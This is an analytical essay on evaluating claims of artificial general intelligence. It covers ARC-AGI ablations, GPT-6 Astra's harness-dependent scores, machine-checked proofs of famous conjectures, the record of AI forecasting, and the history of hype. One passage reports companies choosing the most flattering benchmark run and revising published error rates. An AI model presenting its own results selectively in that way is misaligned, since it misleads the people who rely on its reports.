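The experiments discredit one kind of evidence, the discovery of meaningful patterns inside a model. They have no bearing on a system that solves an unfamiliar problem in front of witnesses. A determined sceptic can apply the null hypothesis, that the algorithm absorbed the achievement from the data, to any achievement, and then no result could count for AGI. A sceptic who uses this explanation should say beforehand what a system that merely absorbs its data will fail to do.

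### Which part produced the gain

A comparison can show that a result is real without showing what caused it. The cause matters when someone presents a new method, because they are claiming that the method will keep producing gains. Researchers look for the cause with an ablation, in which they remove one part of the system and measure again.

Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in mid-2025 as an advance towards general-purpose reasoning. The model had only 27 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial language model. Its designers, inspired by the brain, linked a slow module for abstract planning with a fast one for detailed computation. They reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Some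 famous models many times its size scored lower.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, re-tested the model that August on puzzles it had kept from the public. The model scored 32%, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The drop from its score on the public puzzles was fairly large but not scandalous, since the public and hidden sets differ somewhat in difficulty. For such a small model, 32% was still impressive.

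The foundation then tested which parts of the system produced the gain. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer (the standard design behind language models) of similar size, the score came within about five percentage points of the original without any tuning. Much more of the gain came from an outer loop, in which the model repeatedly refines its own answer. The paper had included relatively little about that loop. A single round of refinement added 13 points.

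Training on the test puzzles' own worked examples also mattered a good deal. When the foundation trained the model on those alone, it scored 31% on the public set, against 41% with everything included. So the model had learned rather little that carried over from one puzzle to another, and a general reasoner would need that kind of learning.

Sapient got a real result of 40%, but credited it to the wrong part of its model. Someone who invested in two-speed modules because of that result would have backed the idea that contributed least. It took an ablation to show that refinement loops were worth studying.

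### One model, two scores

Changes outside a model can matter as much as changes inside it. GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats both results as genuine. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success, so a system loses marks if it makes many mistakes before reaching a solution.

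The two harnesses differ mostly in what information Astra retains. With the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them, a process called compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

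| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two well-known figures come from different effort levels. The gap is about 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the most informative comparison, in which Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it does at maximum effort without the adapter.

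ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness makes scores comparable because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It also argues that a future AGI should be able to manage with this harness, because it supplies all the information needed to solve each game. Astra falls short of that second criterion, because people can solve every game and Astra's best score was 62.7%.

OpenAI had argued for the other side before Astra existed, saying that a test should measure a model as its maker designed it to run. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the company's puzzlement that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored low despite having solved open problems in mathematics. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning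 and compaction.

The comparison with human players gives OpenAI's argument some support. The players had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier and did not have to start each turn from their own notes. ARC Prize's measurements also suggest that Astra works less efficiently without this memory. In the cases that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

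Outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning, so they can't tell what the software is preserving. The adapter's advantages also belong to the combination of model and software. A score with the adapter can support a claim about a product, but the Standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals. Many people wrongly mixed the two. The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against Sol's 7.8% without it. The Next Web acknowledged that it had published this comparison too.

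Even within one harness, companies can choose the most flattering score to publish. Live Science reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave the score as 98.6%, while the published page gave 99.9%. Those are ARC Prize's figures for maximum and high effort respectively, so someone probably switched to the better run. The change is small, but Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, see a habit of what they call "benchmaxxing", running tests repeatedly under slightly different conditions in search of the highest score. They also noticed that OpenAI lowered Astra's published rate of made-up answers from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch and then changed it back.

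Even with these caveats, the result is not trivial. The test games were unfamiliar, so memorisation is a poor explanation. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had taken its human baseline from roughly 500 members of the public and counted only those who finished a level, so people who got stuck did not make the baseline easier to beat. It had also expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and it admitted that Astra had proved this wrong.

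OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that Astra had saturated the benchmark, meaning it had reached the top of the scale. The design of the test supports ARC Prize's warning that saturation is not proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system with that ability would do well at the games, but so might one that could not learn nursing or run a project whose goal changes halfway through.

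Other test results give some reason for the caution. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found that Astra matched Sol on its overall index but did worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. A jump in general ability should have shown up in these results too.

### From a proof to general intelligence

The mathematical announcements of late 2026 pose a harder problem because they were far more impressive than a score on a set of games, and at least one has stood up to unusually thorough checking.

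Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Someone has to check that, and also that the proof relies on no extra assumptions.

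Volunteers did this within a day. On 21 November, the people who develop Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified four things in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the library's wording of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that his theorem matched the library's wording exactly. Several proof checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, had accepted the proof itself. The checkers read an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

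*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker processed all 1,484,729 declarations behind them without an error. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. Ten days after the release, nobody had documented a serious error, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

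So the proof had already passed when Elon Musk and Yann LeCun argued about it on 22 November. Machines had checked the logic, so there was no need to wait the months that referees usually take. The checks also made Alpöge's own reliability nearly irrelevant. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge warned that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense" and later admitted that the length he had given for an unreleased written version was a joke.

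Human understanding is much further behind. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but does not derive a crucial arithmetic bound. Both rely on the Lean proof for what is missing. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times) notes that the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. The absence of a prize is therefore not evidence against the proof.

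The evidence for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is good but less thorough than the repeated public checks of the Riemann proof. On 8 September the company announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI formulated the result in Lean. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans". Still, a favourable judgement from experts is far better support than most claims about AGI get.

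### Who did what

If both proofs are correct, there is still the question of which system they are evidence about. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI ran nearly 100 AI agents on an easier problem for about 50 hours, then about 10,000 on Navier–Stokes itself for 88 hours. The agents ran on OpenAI's more capable internal system, and Astra only put the proof into Lean afterwards, which took 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credited AI in its headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary, which shows that credit was unsettled.

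The agents also had a considerable advantage in that OpenAI had reason to think the problem was within reach. Mathematicians had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next great problem to be solved, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had solved a related one. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that mathematicians working on closely related results had used OpenAI's products with unpublished drafts, and that the company at first could not rule out that anonymised data from such use had helped to improve its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents looked at the drafts, and there is no evidence that the proof drew on them. But outsiders can't check whether the drafts contributed without access to the training data, the same obstacle that critics of the "Sparks" paper faced.

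The Riemann proof came from a different company, model and way of working. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He says he found a substitute for the step that fails with whole numbers, and that Claude worked out the crucial details and "far outpaced" him near the end. He did not say which version of Claude he used. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* calls this "centaur science", in which people and machines discover together what neither could have found alone. The result is strong evidence of what an outstanding number theorist can do with Claude, but weaker evidence of what Claude could do with someone else or by itself.

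If one system proves theorems, another wins unfamiliar games and a third writes software, their combined results do not show that AGI has arrived. People who add such results together confuse "for every task, some system can do it" with "some system can do every task". A hospital's staff can between them perform heart surgery, read X-rays and repair the lifts, but the lift engineer cannot do the surgery. A company could reply that it will connect its systems and send each task to the best one. That would be a good candidate for AGI, but the company would have to build the combination and let people test it as a single system, including its ability to choose the right part for an unfamiliar task.

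A single system's great feat doesn't settle the matter either. In people, a brilliant proof is a fair sign of wider ability, because human mental abilities tend to go together. We would assume that a mathematician of Alpöge's standard could follow a film. Machines' abilities often don't go together in this way. Astra, for example, plays unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people but got worse at customer support.

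Musk took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived, but one success can't establish a claim about all abilities. LeCun's reply about self-driving cars, quoted by NDTV, is more logical because one clear failure can refute such a claim. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. One user objected that a 17-year-old learner driver has had "17 years of training". That is fair, but people get this training from ordinary life and don't need billions of hours of recorded driving.

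LeCun's examples are weak too, because he also pooled different systems. Claude proved the theorem and other companies' software drives the cars, so a car's failure in heavy snow is little evidence of what Claude can do. LeCun's argument works if a superintelligence would by definition be able to drive, or could quickly build something that does. Many definitions of AGI leave out physical skills, and under those his examples don't count. A better reply to Musk would have been to test the system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis on a long and varied list of ordinary work, and see what it could not do.

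### A checklist

- Write down the best explanation that involves no general intelligence, and estimate how often it would produce the same result.
- Look for a dull comparison, such as an untrained network or a simple statistical model.
- If the claim is about a new method, find out whether anyone removed the new part and measured again.
- Check whether outsiders ran the test, and whether the system could have learned the material in advance.
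- Compare scores only when the harness and other test conditions match, and find out how many runs the claimant chose from.
- Credit each system only with its own results, and note what people contributed.
- Ask what the experts confirmed. They may have checked a proof without endorsing any conclusion about AGI.
- Look for ordinary tasks at which the same system fails.

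## Weighing the claimant's record and interests

Many claims about AGI come with too little evidence for these checks. A company may keep its method secret, and nobody can check in 2026 whether a forecast for 2030 is right. People then rely on what they know about the speaker, such as whether he has been right before and what he stands to gain.

A claimant's record and interests should matter less when more of the evidence is public. Once volunteers had checked the Riemann proof in Lean, Levent Alpöge's reliability hardly mattered. But when Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, outsiders had little evidence besides his word.

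Secrecy by itself is weak evidence either way, because a company would hide a real method from its rivals and might also hide the lack of one. But claimants can often show what a system does without revealing how it works, by letting outsiders test it on problems the company has never seen. If a claimant says the system already works but refuses such a test, there is reason to be somewhat more suspicious.

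### Sixty years of predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied the record of past AI predictions as a whole. They used 257 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, that two researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for machines that could match people. Their wording varied a good deal, so Armstrong turned each one into a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range, and used his judgement for phrases like "during this century".

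The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by 50 years. Many predictions, though, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from those that had already failed.

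The cluster of predictions about 20 years away could come from self-interest or from honest forecasting. A date that far off makes the predictor's work seem important now, and nobody can prove him wrong during his current career. But someone who thinks AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always put the even-odds date about 23 years ahead, in 1970 as much as in 2010. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from the forecasting research group AI Impacts, makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs about the date look the same after time has passed.

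The comparison between experts and amateurs rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and counted its "expert authority" category as the experts. That category seems to have included both experts who gave no reasons and amateurs who relied on experts. Experts who offered an argument or a model were grouped with most of the amateurs, so Ben Goertzel counted as a non-expert and the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups.

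Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. By then, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had repeated the finding, so anyone who cites that paper for it repeats the error.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them. Separately, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the list that the group cut to 65 predictions by removing duplicates, surveys that counted as a single prediction, and entries that didn't seem to be about general AI.

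| Group | 10–25 years ahead (Armstrong) | More than 75 years ahead (Armstrong) | Median date, predictions since 2000 (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The medians come from only 13 predictions by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers and six in each of the remaining groups. AI Impacts also hadn't checked whether AGI researchers differed from other AI researchers only because they had made their predictions earlier. Still, the 18-year gap between the two is large and in the expected direction. AI Impacts (2015) attributed such optimism to selection, because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to become experts on it, and thought the resulting bias could amount to decades.

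Selective publication adds a smaller bias. In a rough comparison, surveys gave predicted dates about a decade later than voluntary statements by similar people. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that biases in what people publish make the median prediction earlier by less than a decade.

Another problem with Armstrong and Sotala's comparison is that failed predictions are mostly short-range ones. A 1990 prediction that AI would take 20 years had failed by 2012, but a 50-year prediction could not yet have failed. The resemblance between failed predictions and the whole list therefore doesn't show that recent forecasters repeat old mistakes. AI Impacts made this objection and then directly compared predictions from before and after 2000. The two sets were similar, which counts somewhat against the newer predictions if the older ones came from bad methods.

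None of this resolves the experts' disagreement. They gave dates decades apart for the same event, so most of them must be wrong by a wide margin.

### What would count as a good record

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions into four types: dates, scenarios ("if this happens, that will follow"), plans ("this method will reach that goal"), and claims about obstacles or about the field as a whole. Altman's statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI is a plan, and his statement that it would have AGI by the end of 2026 is a date. Someone can be good at one type and poor at another, as when a capable engineer knows what to build but badly misjudges how long it will take.

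They also ask whether the prediction comes from a causal model, an extrapolated trend, a generalisation from similar cases, a philosophical argument or the predictor's own judgement. They trust models more than judgement, because experts are often better at building models than at making predictions themselves.

Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right. Predicting AGI meets neither condition, so hardly anyone can have a real track record at it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking instead at a person's smaller predictions, their willingness to make clear claims that could be proved wrong, and how closely they follow the data. They admit that judging these qualities is also subjective. An expert's own assessment of their record is no substitute, since volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were far harsher than he was.

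A record of finishing projects on time is useful only if the remaining work is of the same kind. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", which money and effort can complete, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Managers estimate grind fairly well, at least on other people's projects, but nobody can schedule an insight. The 2012 paper illustrated this with the Riemann hypothesis. The problem's age suggested that a proof probably wasn't close, but nobody had a sound way to predict the date. Alpöge announced his proof 14 years after the paper. Someone who says that larger models will become AGI by a given year is assuming that only grind remains, and has to argue for that assumption.

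Success in one field also makes people seem reliable in others, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect. Jensen Huang has built one of the world's most important companies, but he has a weaker record of judging when AI problems are solved. Thais (2024) recalls in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that Huang said in 2017 that self-driving cars could become real "right now". Driverless cars carry paying passengers today, so he was right about the direction but several years early. A listener could reasonably allow for a similar error in the claim that "AGI has arrived".

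### What the consensus is worth

A large group of experts may be more reliable than any one of them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

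The figure describes opinion in early 2025. The respondents had not seen GPT-5, let alone Astra or the mathematical proofs of late 2026. They could also choose which sets of questions to answer. Just over 55% chose the questions on reasoning and 31% chose those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% may come from a self-selected part of the sample. About two-thirds of all respondents worked mainly in academia, and a fifth were students.

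The question is also out of date, because "current approaches" meant the methods of early 2025. Developers have since changed how they train models and how much software they put around them. If one of these newer systems became AGI, people would argue about whether scaling had produced it.

More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and from people with strong forecasting records, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Astra's efficiency at the ARC Prize Foundation's games also exceeded expectations.

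This doesn't prove the 76% wrong, because they were asked whether a method would reach AGI, while the institute looked at benchmark performance. An expert could badly underestimate next year's scores and still be right that the method will stall before AGI. But anyone who was surprised by how far the method got should be less sure about where it will stop.

The institute's finding also seems to contradict AI Impacts, which thought in 2015 that experts expected human-level AI too soon. Both could be right, because AI Impacts was worried about enthusiasts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, while the institute compared an expert panel's middle forecast with actual test scores. So listeners have no simple correction to apply, such as adding ten years to experts' forecasts.

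Expert opinion can also move quickly. Between two similar surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, their combined estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Machines had improved in the meantime, but an estimate that moves so far in about a year was never very firm. Contradicting the consensus is a reason to ask for good evidence for a new claim, but not much of a reason to reject that evidence once it exists. The experts' past pessimism also does little to support any particular claim, since they could have underestimated AI progress in general and still be right to doubt a particular method.

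### Who gains from being believed

Thais defines AI hype as claims about a system's performance or abilities that lack support from sound experiments or theory. A claim can therefore be hype even if it is true. She holds researchers responsible for much of the hype, although many people blame journalists or investors. For instance, some researchers write that a model understands language when they have shown only that it scores well on a multiple-choice test.

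Thais reports that private investors put about $93.5 billion into AI in 2022, 18 times as much as in 2013, and that they expect quick returns. This makes researchers who exaggerate the novelty and speed of their work more likely to get funding than those who emphasize its reliability. A few companies have gone beyond exaggeration, including Baidu, a Chinese technology company that cheated on a well-known image-recognition benchmark to get better numbers for its marketing.

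Academic careers create a similar pressure. The roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired the AAAI report's chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025). Of those who answered its survey questions, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI matched reality, and 74% said hype was driving the direction of research. If they are right, a researcher who wants papers and grants has good reason to call a result a step towards AGI. But only 36% of the survey's respondents answered these questions, and people who worry about hype were probably the most likely to answer.

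*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains why AGI suits investors particularly well. Ordinary hype is a promise of something soon, followed by disappointment, while "deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some vague future date. Nobody can check that promise now, so interest and investment can continue for years. The vagueness also lets different investors imagine different products. A company that promises AGI can change its product or its definition and carry on, whereas a failure to deliver a new kind of insulin would be plain. Greg Brockman's vagueness about which model had begun the AGI era fits this description rather well.

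The theory is more useful for explaining why people pay for AGI than for judging whether AGI is near. Belsunces Gonçalves bases it on selected statements and documents from leading promoters of AGI, and he assumes that AGI is neither clearly defined nor technically feasible. An honest research programme with a distant goal would also make large promises that nobody could check yet. To tell it apart from deep hype, an investor would have to ask for intermediate results that the programme could fail to achieve.

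Claims of AGI can also affect share prices and hiring. Investors who think AGI is near will pay more for shares in the company that seems closest to it, and ambitious engineers will want to work there. Huang benefits as long as AI laboratories keep buying Nvidia's processors, even if OpenAI loses to a competitor. The effect of a single announcement on a share price is hard to measure because other news moves the price at the same time.

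Critics have interests as well. A well-known sceptic gets invitations and readers for being sceptical, and would lose standing if AGI arrived. The academics who made up most of AAAI's sample have less access to large computers than company researchers do, so they have something to lose if scale alone turns out to be enough to reach AGI. Thais notes that critics, too, sometimes describe AI in magical or superhuman terms, which adds to the impression that the machines are extraordinary. The study of hype is also becoming a career, and its first conference took place in September 2025 at Belsunces Gonçalves's university.

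### Discounting a claim without dismissing it

An estate agent would probably say that a roof is sound whether it was or not, so the buyer learns very little from hearing it. That doesn't mean the roof leaks. The buyer should ignore what the agent says and have the roof inspected.

The same reasoning applies to AGI. Testimony is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to give it if it were false. A speaker with a strong interest in a claim is likely to make it whether or not it is true, so his testimony should barely change anyone's mind. It also shouldn't make a listener think the claim less likely than before, unless people with that interest make such claims more often when they are false. Someone who answers "AGI has arrived" with "he sells chips" has explained why Huang's opinion carries little weight, but has given no evidence about Astra.

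People who speak against their interests deserve more attention than usual. Shane Legg did so when he agreed with Gary Marcus, a much less optimistic observer, that others had lowered the standard for AGI. What claimants leave out can also be informative. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to show that Astra met the company charter's definition of AGI, but it didn't try to do so in its launch materials. Legal caution might explain that, but so might doubt about the result.

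Suspicions about motives need testing like any other claim. For example, two analyses gave no sign that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, a popular and plausible theory that the editor Kevin Kelly named the Maes–Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala checked 55 predictions and found that only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts found practically no correlation between a person's age and how far away they placed human-level AI.

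### Claimants nobody has heard of

Unlike Huang, an unknown person who announces a path to AGI is usually ignored. There are too many papers to read, and AAAI's report warns that their volume is straining peer review. An expert who read every unsolicited theory of intelligence would have no time for anything else. A company can buy attention, as the start-up VERSES did with an open letter to OpenAI in 2023, but most individuals can't.

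Readers therefore look for cheap warning signs. Some concern the work itself:

- The manuscript solves every problem of intelligence at once.
- It ignores earlier attempts and why they failed.
- It depends on private vocabulary that the writer never defines.
- It describes no working system and no result that would count against the theory.

Other common signs concern only the writer, such as a missing university address, awkward English or an unfashionable background. Using them saves time, but it breaks Merton's norm of universalism. They are also getting less useful, because language models now let anyone produce a fluent, professional-looking paper without knowing the subject.

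The case of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus shows what a field can lose by ignoring outsiders. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he compared AI research to alchemy. Armstrong and colleagues find nothing in his background to suggest expertise in AI. Yet he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that ambiguity and context in language would be much harder for computers to handle than researchers supposed. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who had about the best credentials available, were far too hopeful about the same problems.

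Dreyfus also went too far. He thought computers might be near their limit and that nothing could be done at the time to work directly towards intelligent machines. Today's language models handle ambiguity well enough that this now looks badly wrong. His mocking tone didn't help him get a hearing. Still, Armstrong and colleagues think researchers in 1965 could have noticed two good signs in his paper, neither of which depends on his job title: he knew the field's work well, and many of his claims were specific enough to be at least partly testable.

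Neglected outsiders like Dreyfus are occasionally right, but Armstrong and colleagues say that outsiders' predictions are most often wrong. They recommend judging a non-expert's argument without knowing who wrote it. If that is impossible, readers can imagine that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and see whether their opinion of it changes. Armstrong and colleagues give a non-expert no benefit of the doubt for a weak step in the argument, because he has no expertise to justify it.

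Blind judging works only after someone has agreed to read the paper. Some unfairness in choosing what to read is unavoidable, because readers have limited time and most such manuscripts are wrong. A reader can reasonably use the odds that a paper is wrong to decide what to read first, but those odds don't show that a particular paper contains an error. If he hasn't read it, saying he doesn't have time is more honest than calling it nonsense.

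Tests that anyone can enter are fairer. The ARC Prize Foundation seriously examined the start-up Sapient's program because it could attempt the foundation's puzzles, and the program faced the same hidden puzzles as a famous laboratory's would. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean similarly applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Someone with only an idea still can't use these tests, so the most useful advice to an unknown theorist is to build the smallest system that could show the idea working.

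Universalism also means checking famous people's claims for the warning signs. An editor would have deleted Huang's "AGI has arrived" if it had come from an unknown address with no supporting material.

### A worked example

The numbers below illustrate how to weigh a claimant's identity together with the evidence. They are hypothetical, because nobody has measured how often claims of a path to AGI turn out to be true.

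Suppose a researcher claims that a new method leads to AGI, and a listener gives such claims a 1 in 100 chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. The researcher then reports a benchmark result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The result raises the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%, so the claim is still very probably false.

Next, an independent group runs an ablation, and the score falls sharply without the new part. Suppose this result is eight times as likely if the claim is true, because false claims often get their scores from something ordinary. The odds rise to 24 to 99, a probability of about 20%. The ablation raises the odds much more than the benchmark did, mainly because a false claim was more likely to fail it.

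The multiplication is valid only if the second result adds new information. If leaked test questions could produce both the high score and the collapse, the listener is counting one piece of evidence twice. The factor of eight must therefore be estimated after taking the benchmark result into account.

Suppose a chip manufacturer's chief executive endorses the method. He would have been almost as likely to endorse it if the claim were false, so the listener multiplies the odds by only 1.1. The probability rises from about 20% to 21%.

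An unknown outsider's claim might start at a much lower probability, 1 in 10,000. The same benchmark result and ablation would raise it to only about 0.24%. They multiply the odds by 24, as they did for the established researcher, though the result may look unfair. Two further results, each ten times likelier if his claim is true, would raise the probability to about 19%. Universalism, on this view, requires listeners to give the same evidence the same weight whoever produces it, and to let enough evidence overcome a low starting point.

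If there were a 20% chance that the method was a true path, the researcher would still have a hard decision about whether to announce it. A simple comparison of expected losses favors announcing it only if missing a true path would be at least about four times as bad as raising a false alarm.

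## What a premature claim costs

To weigh a false alarm against a miss, we need some idea of how much harm a false alarm does. The usual argument that it does a great deal is that researchers' excessive claims lead funders and the public to expect too much. When the machines disappoint them, they lose trust in the field and stop paying for it. AI researchers call the resulting slump an AI winter, and most histories count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. *A brief history of AI* (2021) explains the first in much this way, with media hype and experts' exaggerations leading to major cuts in funding.

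A premature claim may not lead to a funding cut. Funders may not believe the claim, or they may take a disappointment calmly. They may also cut a budget for reasons unrelated to what anyone promised.

### What the pioneers promised

The founders of AI planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, as a two-month project for ten men. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, which included getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. *AI prediction case study 1*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, argues that this was reasonable to believe in 1955. Computers could already do mathematics that had previously required highly skilled people, and nobody had much reason to suspect that parsing English would be harder.

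In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's design for a machine that learned from examples and was loosely modelled on nerve cells. In the modest demonstration, a computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from those marked on the right. The New York Times called the perceptron the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". People soon made similar claims about symbolic AI, a rival approach that relied on logic, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

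Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first programs to prove theorems, were the best-known optimists on the symbolic side. In a 1957 talk that the two published the next year, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Muehlhauser (2016) traced these and many other early predictions to their original sources.

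| Who and when | What they promised | By when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth organisers, 1955 | A significant advance on language, abstraction or a similar problem | End of summer 1956 | The problems proved far harder than they thought |
| Simon and Newell, 1957–58 | A computer as world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| US Navy, 1958 | A perceptron that could walk, talk and be conscious | No firm date | Machines that learned to recognise simple shapes |
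| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Nothing close by 1980 |
| I. J. Good, mathematician, 1962 | Machines that design better machines and take over scientific research | 1978 | By 1970 Good had moved a similar forecast to about 1994 |
| Marvin Minsky, MIT, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Unsolved a generation later |

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with a single layer cannot compute some very simple functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The proof did not apply to networks with more layers, but funding for neural network research soon "dwindled to almost nothing", according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

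Dreyfus's "alchemy" paper of 1965 also gave researchers a public warning about the symbolic programs. Muehlhauser expected it to be weak, but after reading it he concluded that Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded, and those who did often misrepresented what he had written. They could have lowered expectations themselves at that point with little harm.

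In 1973 James Lighthill, a mathematician and an influential outsider to AI, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that no part of it had yet produced "the major impact that was then promised" (quoted in *NLP Meets the World*, 2025). The British government then ended its support for AI research in all but two universities.

### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser studied the field's past hype for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether that hype was a reason to distrust current forecasts. He read or skimmed several histories and placed its peak between 1956 and 1973. He also found that people often exaggerate how bad the hype was.

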